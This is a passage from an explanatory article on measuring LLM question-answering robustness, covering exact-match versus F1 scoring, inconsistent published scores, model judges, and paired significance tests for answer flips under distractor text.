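- **Documents.** Zhang and colleagues supplied only the supporting passages, which should have made the questions easier, yet their EM is the second lowest. Wu and colleagues used the dataset's own documents, including irrelevant ones. But even with no documents, GPT-3.5 scored 5.60 in their paper and 30.30 in Zhao and colleagues', so the documents cannot account for that gap.
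- **Test questions.** Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 questions at random from the validation set. A different random sample of that size would rarely change EM by more than about 3 points.
- **Model version.** Zhang and colleagues used the version labelled 0125. The other papers name only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI revised several times. A revision could change how the model words its answers as well as how many it gets right.
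- **Prompts.** Wu and colleagues used three fixed worked examples, while Zhang and colleagues chose two for each question by similarity. Examples teach the model an answer format as well as a way to reason.

Wording and extraction together are the most likely explanation. The prompt and model version affect how the model words its answer, and the extraction rule determines whether that wording counts. None of the four papers gives enough detail to separate these effects.

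### Scores that cannot both be right

Average F1 can never be lower than average EM on the same predictions. To see why, take question $i$ with prediction $p_i$ and reference $r_i$, which have $c$ words in common after normalisation. If they match exactly, every word is shared:

$$\text{EM}_i = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; c = |p_i| = |r_i| \;\Rightarrow\; P = R = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; F_{1,i} = 1$$

If they do not match exactly, $\text{EM}_i = 0$, and $F_{1,i}$ cannot be negative. So $F_{1,i} \ge \text{EM}_i$ for every question, and the same holds for the averages:

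$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_{1,i} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{EM}_i$$

An exception is the band name "The The", which normalisation deletes entirely because it consists only of articles. A correct prediction and the reference answer both become empty strings, which match exactly but share no words, so EM is 1 and F1 is 0. Such answers are too rare to affect an average noticeably.

The result also holds when a question has several references and the program keeps the best score on each measure. It holds even if a paper calculates F1 from average precision and average recall, because neither average can be lower than EM.

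Several of Li and colleagues' results break this rule:

| Test, with GPT-3.5-turbo | Method | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, item replaced | DeCoT | 29.47 | 26.89 |
| MuSiQue | CP | 75.16 | 63.61 |
| MuSiQue | ACPS | 77.01 | 67.15 |

The MuSiQue problem is too widespread to be a single typing error. EM is higher than F1 in all six MuSiQue rows of the paper's ablation table and in all ten rows of the table that varies the number of sketches and clusters. The main results in the other three papers pass the check.

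The rule shows that at least one score in each pair is wrong or uses a different definition, but not which one. On MuSiQue, the EM scores look more suspicious. CP and DeCoT have almost the same F1 (63.61 and 63.59), but CP's EM is 28.6 points higher. When Zhang and colleagues tested CP themselves with GPT-3.5, on MuSiQue questions with at least three steps, F1 was similar at 65.40 but EM was only 50.13.

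DeCoT's F1 score on the altered HotpotQA is more likely to be wrong than its EM score. The other seven methods have F1 scores 10.9 to 13.4 points above their EM scores. If DeCoT followed the same pattern, its F1 would be between 40 and 43. That would be a drop of 25 to 28 points instead of 41, close to its 24-point drop in EM.

One possible cause is a looser form of EM that accepts any output containing the reference. If the reference is "Marie", a 20-word sentence that includes it would get an EM of 1 but an F1 of about 0.1. Li and colleagues may also have scored different runs for the two measures, or made mistakes when copying results. Their main table gives answer-only prompting with LLaMA-3 the same scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, 32.55 EM and 43.18 F1, which looks like a copying error.

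These inconsistencies undermine the claim that ACPS beats most other methods on MuSiQue by about 30 points of EM. They also mean we can't trust the size of the 14.6-point EM loss that Li and colleagues found on MuSiQue after removing the weights from ACPS's vote.

These errors do not directly contradict ACPS's scores on the original, altered or shuffled HotpotQA, which all pass the check. Those scores may be fine if the errors came from copying, but they could also be wrong if the errors came from the scoring program, because passing the check only shows that two numbers are compatible. The raw outputs would show which explanation is right.

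### Reading the two scores together

When an answer changes from the correct "Marie" to "most likely Marie", its EM falls by 1 and its F1 by 0.5. When it changes to "Jaret", or to something the program cannot extract, both fall by 1. A fall in EM with little change in F1 therefore suggests a change in wording, while a similar fall in both suggests wrong or missing answers.

CP's results on SciQ with shuffled sentences fit the first pattern. EM fell by 1.80 points and F1 by only 0.62. Adding one word to a correct one-word answer lowers its F1 by a third, so if this happened to 1.8% of answers, F1 would fall by 0.60 points. Shuffling may have changed how CP's answers were worded without making more of them wrong.

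On SciQ with injected text, CoT's F1 fell slightly more than its EM, which fits the second pattern. Missing answers could explain most of the loss. If about one in nine outputs, right and wrong alike, stopped containing an extractable answer, F1 would fall to the reported 60.32 and EM to about 45, close to the reported 43.78.

The self-consistency results provide some evidence that the model also made more real mistakes. If outputs without an extractable answer don't count in the vote, a few more of them should barely affect the result, but self-consistency lost 4.12 points of EM and 3.25 points of F1.

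Comparing the two scores also helps explain the odd rise on shuffled HotpotQA, where CoT gained 12.23 points of EM but only 8.85 of F1. Assume that no other answers changed. If every new exact match had previously scored zero on F1, the two gains would be equal. If they had all been near misses with an F1 of 0.67, F1 would have risen by only about 4 points. The reported gains would result if about two-fifths were near misses and the rest had scored zero. Part of CoT's low score on the original documents may therefore have been due to wording.

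F1 has a weakness of its own, because it rewards any shared word. In Zhang and colleagues' question about the Walton family, the reference is "Sam Walton". EM would be 0 for each of these answers, but F1 varies:

| Answer | Right person? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| John | No | 0 |
| John Walton | No | 0.50 |
| Samuel Moore Walton | Yes | 0.40 |
| Sam | Yes | 0.67 |

F1 can score the wrong man's name higher than the right man's full name. If an alteration made the model answer "John Walton" instead of "John", F1 would rise from 0 to 0.50 even though both answers are wrong.

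Reference answers can also be more specific than the question requires. In an example from Wu and colleagues, CoT answered "mathematics" to a question about Mark Goresky's field of work, which counts as wrong because the reference is "topology".

### Human and model judges

A more direct approach is to have a person or another language model judge whether an answer means the same as the reference. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds of judge with EM and F1. They prompted eight open models to reason step by step, without worked examples, on questions from HotpotQA and three similar datasets. Two of the researchers labelled 1,288 answers as correct or incorrect.

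Exact match had a correlation of only 0.22 with the human labels, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. F1 had a correlation of 0.40 when answers scoring at least 0.5 counted as correct, and at most 0.451 at the other thresholds tested. Three model judges had correlations of 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, and Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest.

F1 can give correct answers low scores because of their wording. For one question, the reference answer is "2", and a model answered that "Two field goals" were made. This answer has an F1 of zero because "2" and "two" are different strings. For another, the reference is "stroke", and a different model wrote a sentence naming a film director and saying the director died of complications from a stroke. The extra words reduce F1 to 0.22.

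These errors can change which model looks better. The last column shows the share of answers on HotpotQA that the Qwen judge accepted:

| Model | EM | F1 | Accepted by the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |

The judge accepted slightly more of Mixtral's answers than of Qwen 2 7B's, even though Mixtral's EM is very low. The other two judges accepted 85.9% and 89.0% of Mixtral's answers. Mixtral's EM and F1 are similar to GPT-3.5's in the DeCoT paper, so GPT-3.5 may have found many more answers there than its 5.10 EM suggests. The gap between EM and the judges is probably smaller in tests whose worked examples teach the model to answer briefly.

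*ListQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions have lists as answers, includes a similar comparison on newer models. People labelled 3,313 list items from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5, and a model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with 92.8% of the labels (kappa 0.793, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). F1 here counts whole list items that the judge accepts, not shared words. F1 scores calculated from the judge's labels had a correlation of 0.965 with those calculated from the human labels.

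A model judge can also replace the extraction step. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, describes a comparison of a model judge and pattern-based extraction against 1,200 human labels on exam and maths questions. It presents this as evidence for relying on a judge.

Model judges have weaknesses too. Ho and colleagues' best judge was too lenient on questions about jobs, where its correlation with human judgments was only 0.352. For example, it accepted "hip hop artist" when the reference was "professional wrestler, actor, and hip hop musician". Scores from different judges can also differ by more than the drops in many robustness tests. The three judges accepted between 75.5% and 85.9% of Mistral 7B's answers on HotpotQA.

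The human labels also have weaknesses. Only one person labelled each answer, and some categories were small, with 72 answers about jobs and 16 about dates. Ho and colleagues also discarded 39 of the 200 questions they sampled because the reference answer was wrong. Word matching and judges that rely on the reference can't be expected to score answers to such questions correctly.

Some judging errors matter less for a drop than for a single score. Suppose a judge accepts a share $s$ of right answers and a share $w$ of wrong ones. If the true accuracy falls from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the measured drop is

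$$(s - w)(t_1 - t_2)$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $w = 0.10$, a true drop of 5 points would appear as 4.25 points, but only if the alteration leaves $s$ and $w$ unchanged. EM works like a judge that accepts almost no wrong answers, but the share of correct answers it accepts ($s$) depends heavily on wording, so a change in format alone can cause a drop.

A model judge's error rates could also change, for example if distractors led to longer and more hesitant answers. As a precaution, evaluators can leave the altered documents out of the judging prompt so that the distractors cannot mislead the judge too. This does not necessarily make the judge less accurate. When Ho and colleagues removed the documents, the Qwen judge's correlation with the human labels rose from 0.847 to 0.909.

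## How large must a change be, and can a steady average hide changed answers?

Even with perfect scoring, a small drop can be due to chance, because a test covers a limited number of questions. An average can also stay steady while many answers change, since answers that go from wrong to right cancel out those that go from right to wrong.

### How precise is one score?

SciQ's test set has 1,000 questions, but Welbl and colleagues could release passages for only 884. Zhao and colleagues evaluated methods on the test questions with supporting evidence, which should mean those 884. Some of their scores fit this. CFD-Prompting's exact match (EM) of 63.12% is 558 right answers out of 884, and self-consistency's 60.86% is 538. Of the 22 different EM scores in their robustness table, 11 correspond to a whole number of questions out of 884, and only about two would by chance. The other 11 don't,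 including CFD-Prompting's 62.29 and DeCoT's 61.60 after injection. Those might be averages over several runs, but Zhao and colleagues don't say.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would give a slightly different score, and the standard error estimates how much scores typically vary between draws. If a share $p$ of $n$ answers is right,

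$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

CFD-Prompting's 63.12% on 884 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 59.9% to 66.3%.

After injection, CFD-Prompting led DeCoT by 0.69 points, or about six questions. If the two methods had each answered a separate set of 884 questions, the standard error of that gap would be 2.3 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

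The same arithmetic applies to the strange rise on shuffled HotpotQA, where CoT gained 12.23 points. If Li and colleagues drew separate random samples of questions for the original and shuffled versions, a gap that large would be surprising unless each sample had fewer than about 130 questions. Sampling chance is therefore an unlikely explanation if the test was of ordinary size.

### Paired comparisons

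The 2.3-point figure is usually too large for a robustness test, because each method answers the same questions before and after the alteration. A hard question tends to be hard both times, so much of the luck in choosing questions cancels out. A paired test uses this by comparing the two results for each question.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, use the word "flips" for answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $b$ answers go from right to wrong and $c$ go from wrong to right, the drop is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

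$$\text{SE}_{\text{drop}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

McNemar's test checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend a version of it for checking whether a model has got worse after engineers compress it to save computation. The original statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

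McNemar's statistic compares losses, where a correct answer becomes wrong, with gains, where a wrong answer becomes correct. Questions that don't flip in either direction have no effect on it. If losses and gains are equally likely, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

Here are two invented systems that each start with 558 right answers out of 884 and finish with 551:

| | System A | System B |
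|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 548 | 478 |
| Right, then wrong | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong, then right | 3 | 73 |
| Wrong both times | 323 | 253 |
| Drop (points) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Standard error of the drop | 0.41 | 1.40 |
| McNemar statistic | 3.77 | 0.32 |

System A's drop falls just short of the usual threshold. Kübler and colleagues prefer an exact version of the test that treats each flip as a coin toss and tests only for losses. The chance of at least 10 losses in 13 tosses is 4.6%, so System A's drop would be significant at the 5% level under that version. System B's drop is far from significant under either version.

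System B is much less stable than System A. It changed 153 answers, or 17% of the total, while System A changed 13, or 1.5%. McNemar's test gives System B a low statistic because its losses and gains nearly balance, so the low statistic does not show that its answers are stable.

CFD-Prompting's published result is consistent with either system. It also shows a net loss of about seven correct answers after injection, which could come from as few as 7 flips or as many as 659.

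### What the SciQ drops can show

For a given net loss, more flips make the McNemar statistic smaller. We can therefore calculate how many flips each method could have had on SciQ-Injected before its drop stopped being significant. Some scores don't correspond to whole numbers of questions, so these net losses are approximate:

| Method | Net loss (questions) | Most flips for a significant drop | Share of questions |
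|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only (ICL) | 51 | Any possible number | – |
| CoT | 58 | Any possible number | – |
| CoT-SC | 36 | 336 | 38% |
| CP | 25 | 161 | 18% |
| CAD | 10 | 26 | 3% |
| CFD-Prompting | 7 | 11 | 1.2% |
| DeCoT | 5 | 5 | 0.6% |

CoT's drop is significant however many answers flipped. At most, all 445 of its original right answers could have become wrong and 387 others could have become right, and the statistic would still be 4.04. Self-consistency's drop is very probably real too, since it's hard to believe that one added sentence flipped 38% of its answers. The drops for CAD, CFD-Prompting and DeCoT would be significant only if hardly any answers had improved. (The approximation is also generous when there are so few flips.)

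Comparing the drops of two methods requires more data. DeCoT lost 3.54 points less than self-consistency. Assuming the flips were unrelated, that difference would be significant if 10% of each method's answers flipped (a standard error of about 1.5 points), but not if 20% did (2.1 points). Zhao and colleagues would need to publish results for each question to settle this. The drops of CFD-Prompting and DeCoT differ by 0.25 points, which could be due to chance even if only 1% of each method's answers flipped.

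Comparing many methods at once also makes chance differences more likely. Eight methods make 28 pairs, so if all eight were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would find one or two "significant" differences on average. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 exam questions and argues that ranking claims need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. With eight methods, the simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 28.

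### Showing that a drop is small

Zhao and colleagues describe CFD-Prompting's drop as "minimal". Finding no significant drop would not show this, because a small enough test can miss even a large drop. Singh (2026) makes this point in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* about claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals. None of the 16 claims Singh examined had stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent.

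An equivalence test starts from such a margin, $m$, and asks whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. Singh gives the approximate number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no difference and a share $f$ of answers flip:

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 f}{m^2}$$

With a 2-point margin and 10% of answers flipping, the test needs 1,546 questions. SciQ's 884 questions would be enough only if fewer than about 6% of answers flipped. A true drop of 0.8 points would require more questions because it would be closer to the margin.

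Detecting a small drop also takes many questions. If 10% of answers flip, a paired test on 884 questions has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point drop. Detecting a 1-point drop with the same reliability would take about 7,850 questions, slightly more than the 7,405 in HotpotQA's validation set.

### Why gains and losses cancel

Large opposing changes in answers are common in published results. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models, in which the typical share of flipped answers was about five times the typical change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

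A disturbance can correct about as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this for multiple-choice questions using the gap in probability between a model's most probable option and the next most probable. A small disturbance can reverse these two options when the gap is narrow, and gaps are narrower on average when the model is wrong. In Llama-2-70B, one form of compression changed 13.2% of wrong answers but only 5.0% of right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right.

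Questions about documents have no list of options, so when a wrong answer changes, it could easily become another wrong answer. But the evidence often makes the right answer almost as likely as the wrong one. In the *Hairspray* example, "Marie" lost the vote by only three to two, so almost any disturbance could change the result.

### Reruns and random orders

Answers can flip even when nobody alters the documents. Kübler and colleagues reran an unchanged Llama-3.1-8B with the same command, and 1.3% of its scores flipped. Changing the hardware or the software that ran the model flipped up to 2.8%. Small rounding errors can cause these flips even when the model always picks the most probable next word.

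Random sampling causes many more flips. When Kübler and colleagues allowed a modest amount of randomness, about 20% of scores flipped on each run of MMLU-Pro, a large set of exam questions. If a pipeline answers a question correctly with probability $s$, its score on that question flips between two independent runs with probability $2s(1-s)$, which is 18% when $s$ is 0.9 and 50% when $s$ is 0.5.

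If about 150 of System B's answers also changed in a second run on the original documents, the alteration probably had little effect and System B is unreliable. If only 20 changed, the alteration caused most of the changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this kind of check, comparing two samples from the same model before looking for real changes.

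Shuffling adds another source of chance, since some random orders may make a question easier to answer than others. Suppose a pipeline answers one question correctly 90% of the time in half of all orders and 30% of the time in the rest, for an average of 60%. Suppose it answers another question correctly 60% of the time in every order. With one answer per order, both questions would show a similar mix of right and wrong answers. Researchers need several answers for each order to tell the two apart.

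The order-robustness score from Cao and colleagues uses one response per order, so random sampling lowers it too. If a model has a 60% chance of being right in any order, its three answers will differ in correctness 72% of the time. In a revised version of their study, keeping the best answer across document orders and smaller sets of documents raised accuracy by 8 points for GPT-5 and 15 for a small Qwen model. Some of that gain would probably appear even if the documents stayed the same, because a model is more likely to be right at least once in many attempts than in a single attempt.

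Repeating a shuffle shows how much the result depends on the particular order. Chu and colleagues shuffled three times and got scores up to 3 points apart. Zhao and colleagues report one score per method for shuffled SciQ, where the drops for DeCoT and CFD-Prompting differ by only 0.3 points.

Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from sampling answers. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates this noise from the noise due to the choice of questions, and finds that the sampling noise is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

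However, ten answers to the same question shouldn't be counted as ten separate questions. Miller recommends computing standard errors from each question's average score and allowing for questions that share a passage. Allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. Miller also advises against reducing the model's randomness just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

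### Ten thousand tokens of nonsense

*The Illusion of Robustness* (July 2026) is the most thorough study of answer flips caused by irrelevant text. Zhang and colleagues put made-up words, such as "grfogdm" and "pufozu", before 500 questions each from MMLU-Pro, Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (short factual questions), and 190 from GPQA (hard science questions).

Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times without the made-up words, then 20 more times with them, twice for each of ten different nonsense texts. The models ran with extended reasoning off or at the lowest setting available. GPT-5.4-mini judged the answers.

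For question $i$, let $s_{i0}$ be the chance of a right answer without the text and $s_{ij}$ the chance with text $j$. The average change over $M$ texts is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

Zhang and colleagues define instability as the average size of this change over all $N$ questions, ignoring its direction:

$$\text{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

If one question's accuracy rises from 40% to 60% and another's falls from 80% to 60%, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points. The other measure, worst-tail degradation (WTD), is the average loss among the 10% of questions whose accuracy fell most.

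Measured instability and degradation would both be above zero even if the added text had no effect. With 20 answers in each condition, a question that a model gets right half the time would appear to change by about 13 points on average by chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 simulated experiments, drawing both sides of each comparison from the answers given without added text. They subtracted the simulated averages from the measured values. This correction reduced GPT-5.5's worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 20.6 to 10.0 points, so about half of the raw figure was noise.

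These are the corrected results for two of the four benchmarks, in percentage points:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, average change | Instability | Worst tenth, loss | SimpleQA, average change | Instability | Worst tenth, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 | −0.9 | 2.4 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 | +0.4 | 2.3 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 | −0.7 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
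| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 | −5.9 | 6.9 | 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 | −0.4 | 4.7 | 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 | −1.8 | 9.6 | 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 | −0.5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 34.4 |

GPT-4.1's average on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by almost 20 points. GPT-5.5 and Mistral Large 3 had their largest worst-tenth losses on GPQA. GPT-5.5 lost 12.2 points on its worst tenth there, although its average rose by 0.6 points. Mistral Large 3 lost 53.2 points on its worst tenth, while its average fell by 3.0 points.

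A tenth of GPQA is only 19 questions, so those last figures are imprecise. Zhang and colleagues also used half of the answers to pick the worst questions and the other half to estimate the loss on them. By this method, GPT-5.5 lost 15.6 points (95% interval 6.9 to 24.4) and Mistral lost 61.7 (40.0 to 74.8). Both intervals are wide but well above zero.

Some of the changes were simple mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues added the made-up words, GPT-5.4 worked out 22 / 2 + 9 as 19. It also said that Napoli came second in its 2018–19 Champions League group, although it correctly answered "Liverpool" without the added words. In other cases, the made-up words helped. Asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss, GPT-5.4 wrongly included overheads only when the made-up words were absent.

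### Which questions change?

A question that is fragile for one model is usually no more fragile than average for another. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. The 10% of questions worst affected for one model overlapped with the worst-affected 10% for another only slightly more than they would by chance.

Noise can hide a real correlation, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether each model's changes were repeatable. They split each model's answers into two halves and measured the changes separately in each. The average correlation between the halves was 0.73 on MMLU-Pro, so a moderate correlation between models would have been visible.

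Accuracy was no more likely to change on questions that three AI judges rated as ambiguous to people. The model's own uncertainty was a better guide to the size of the change, though it did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with a modest correlation of 0.21. A developer therefore can't assume that the questions that are risky for one model will be risky for another.

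Even 10 tokens of nonsense caused some instability. GPT-5.4's worst-tail degradation kept growing as the text lengthened to 10,000 tokens, while GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. The affected questions also changed with the length of the text. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. Testing with short irrelevant passages may therefore be a poor way to predict which answers will fail in a long prompt.

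Moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning effort greatly reduced both measures on MMLU-Pro, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Chain-of-thought prompting also helped GPT-4.1, lowering its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4 on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on SimpleQA. Writing out steps may help less on SimpleQA because the model either recalls the fact or doesn't.

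More accurate models were not always steadier. The version of Gemma 4 12B trained to follow instructions scored 78.5% on MMLU, an older exam benchmark, while the base version scored 58.5%. But when Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text, the instruction-trained version lost 40.7 points on its worst tenth of questions, compared with 24.5 for the base version.

None of the questions came with supporting documents, so these figures don't directly predict how often answers would flip in retrieval-augmented generation. Evidence in the prompt might make answers steadier, and real distractors might make them less steady. The instability measure also averages each question's changes across the ten texts before it drops the sign. If one text helps a question and another hurts it by the same amount, the question counts as stable, even though a person who sees only one answer would notice the difference.

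### What should a robustness report contain?

The SciQ and HotpotQA tests would be much more informative with a few additions, some of which require no new experiments:

- **Paired counts.** For each method, give the number of questions that were right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, and wrong both times. Zhao and colleagues and Li and colleagues could calculate these from their existing outputs, if they kept them and used the same questions for each version.
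- **A rerun on the original documents.** This shows how many flips happen without any alteration.
- **Several random versions.** Use several shuffles, or several pieces of irrelevant text, with more than one answer for each. Report the spread as well as the average.
- **Intervals for the drops.** These should come from paired differences and treat all the answers to one question as a group. F1 can use the same approach. For a significance test, Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test, which repeatedly swaps the before and after scores of randomly chosen questions to see how large a drop chance alone would produce.
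- **A margin, stated in advance,** if the report claims that a method is unaffected.
- **The outputs themselves.** Other researchers could then check the scoring. In one of Singh's tests, a different rule for extracting answers raised a model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% without changing a word of its output.

The repeated runs would take a lot of compute for causal prompting methods. Following Zhang and colleagues' design on SciQ, with 40 answers per question, would take 35,360 runs for each method and type of alteration. CFD-Prompting samples 30 chains per run before its counterfactual stage, so it would need more than a million chains.

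A pilot run could reduce computation by identifying questions to skip. When Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B ten times on 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, 5,604 never flipped. They suggest leaving such questions out when the aim is to detect a drop in accuracy, since they add computation without affecting the test. The drop on the remaining questions would overstate the drop across the whole dataset, so researchers would still need the full set to report ordinary accuracy.
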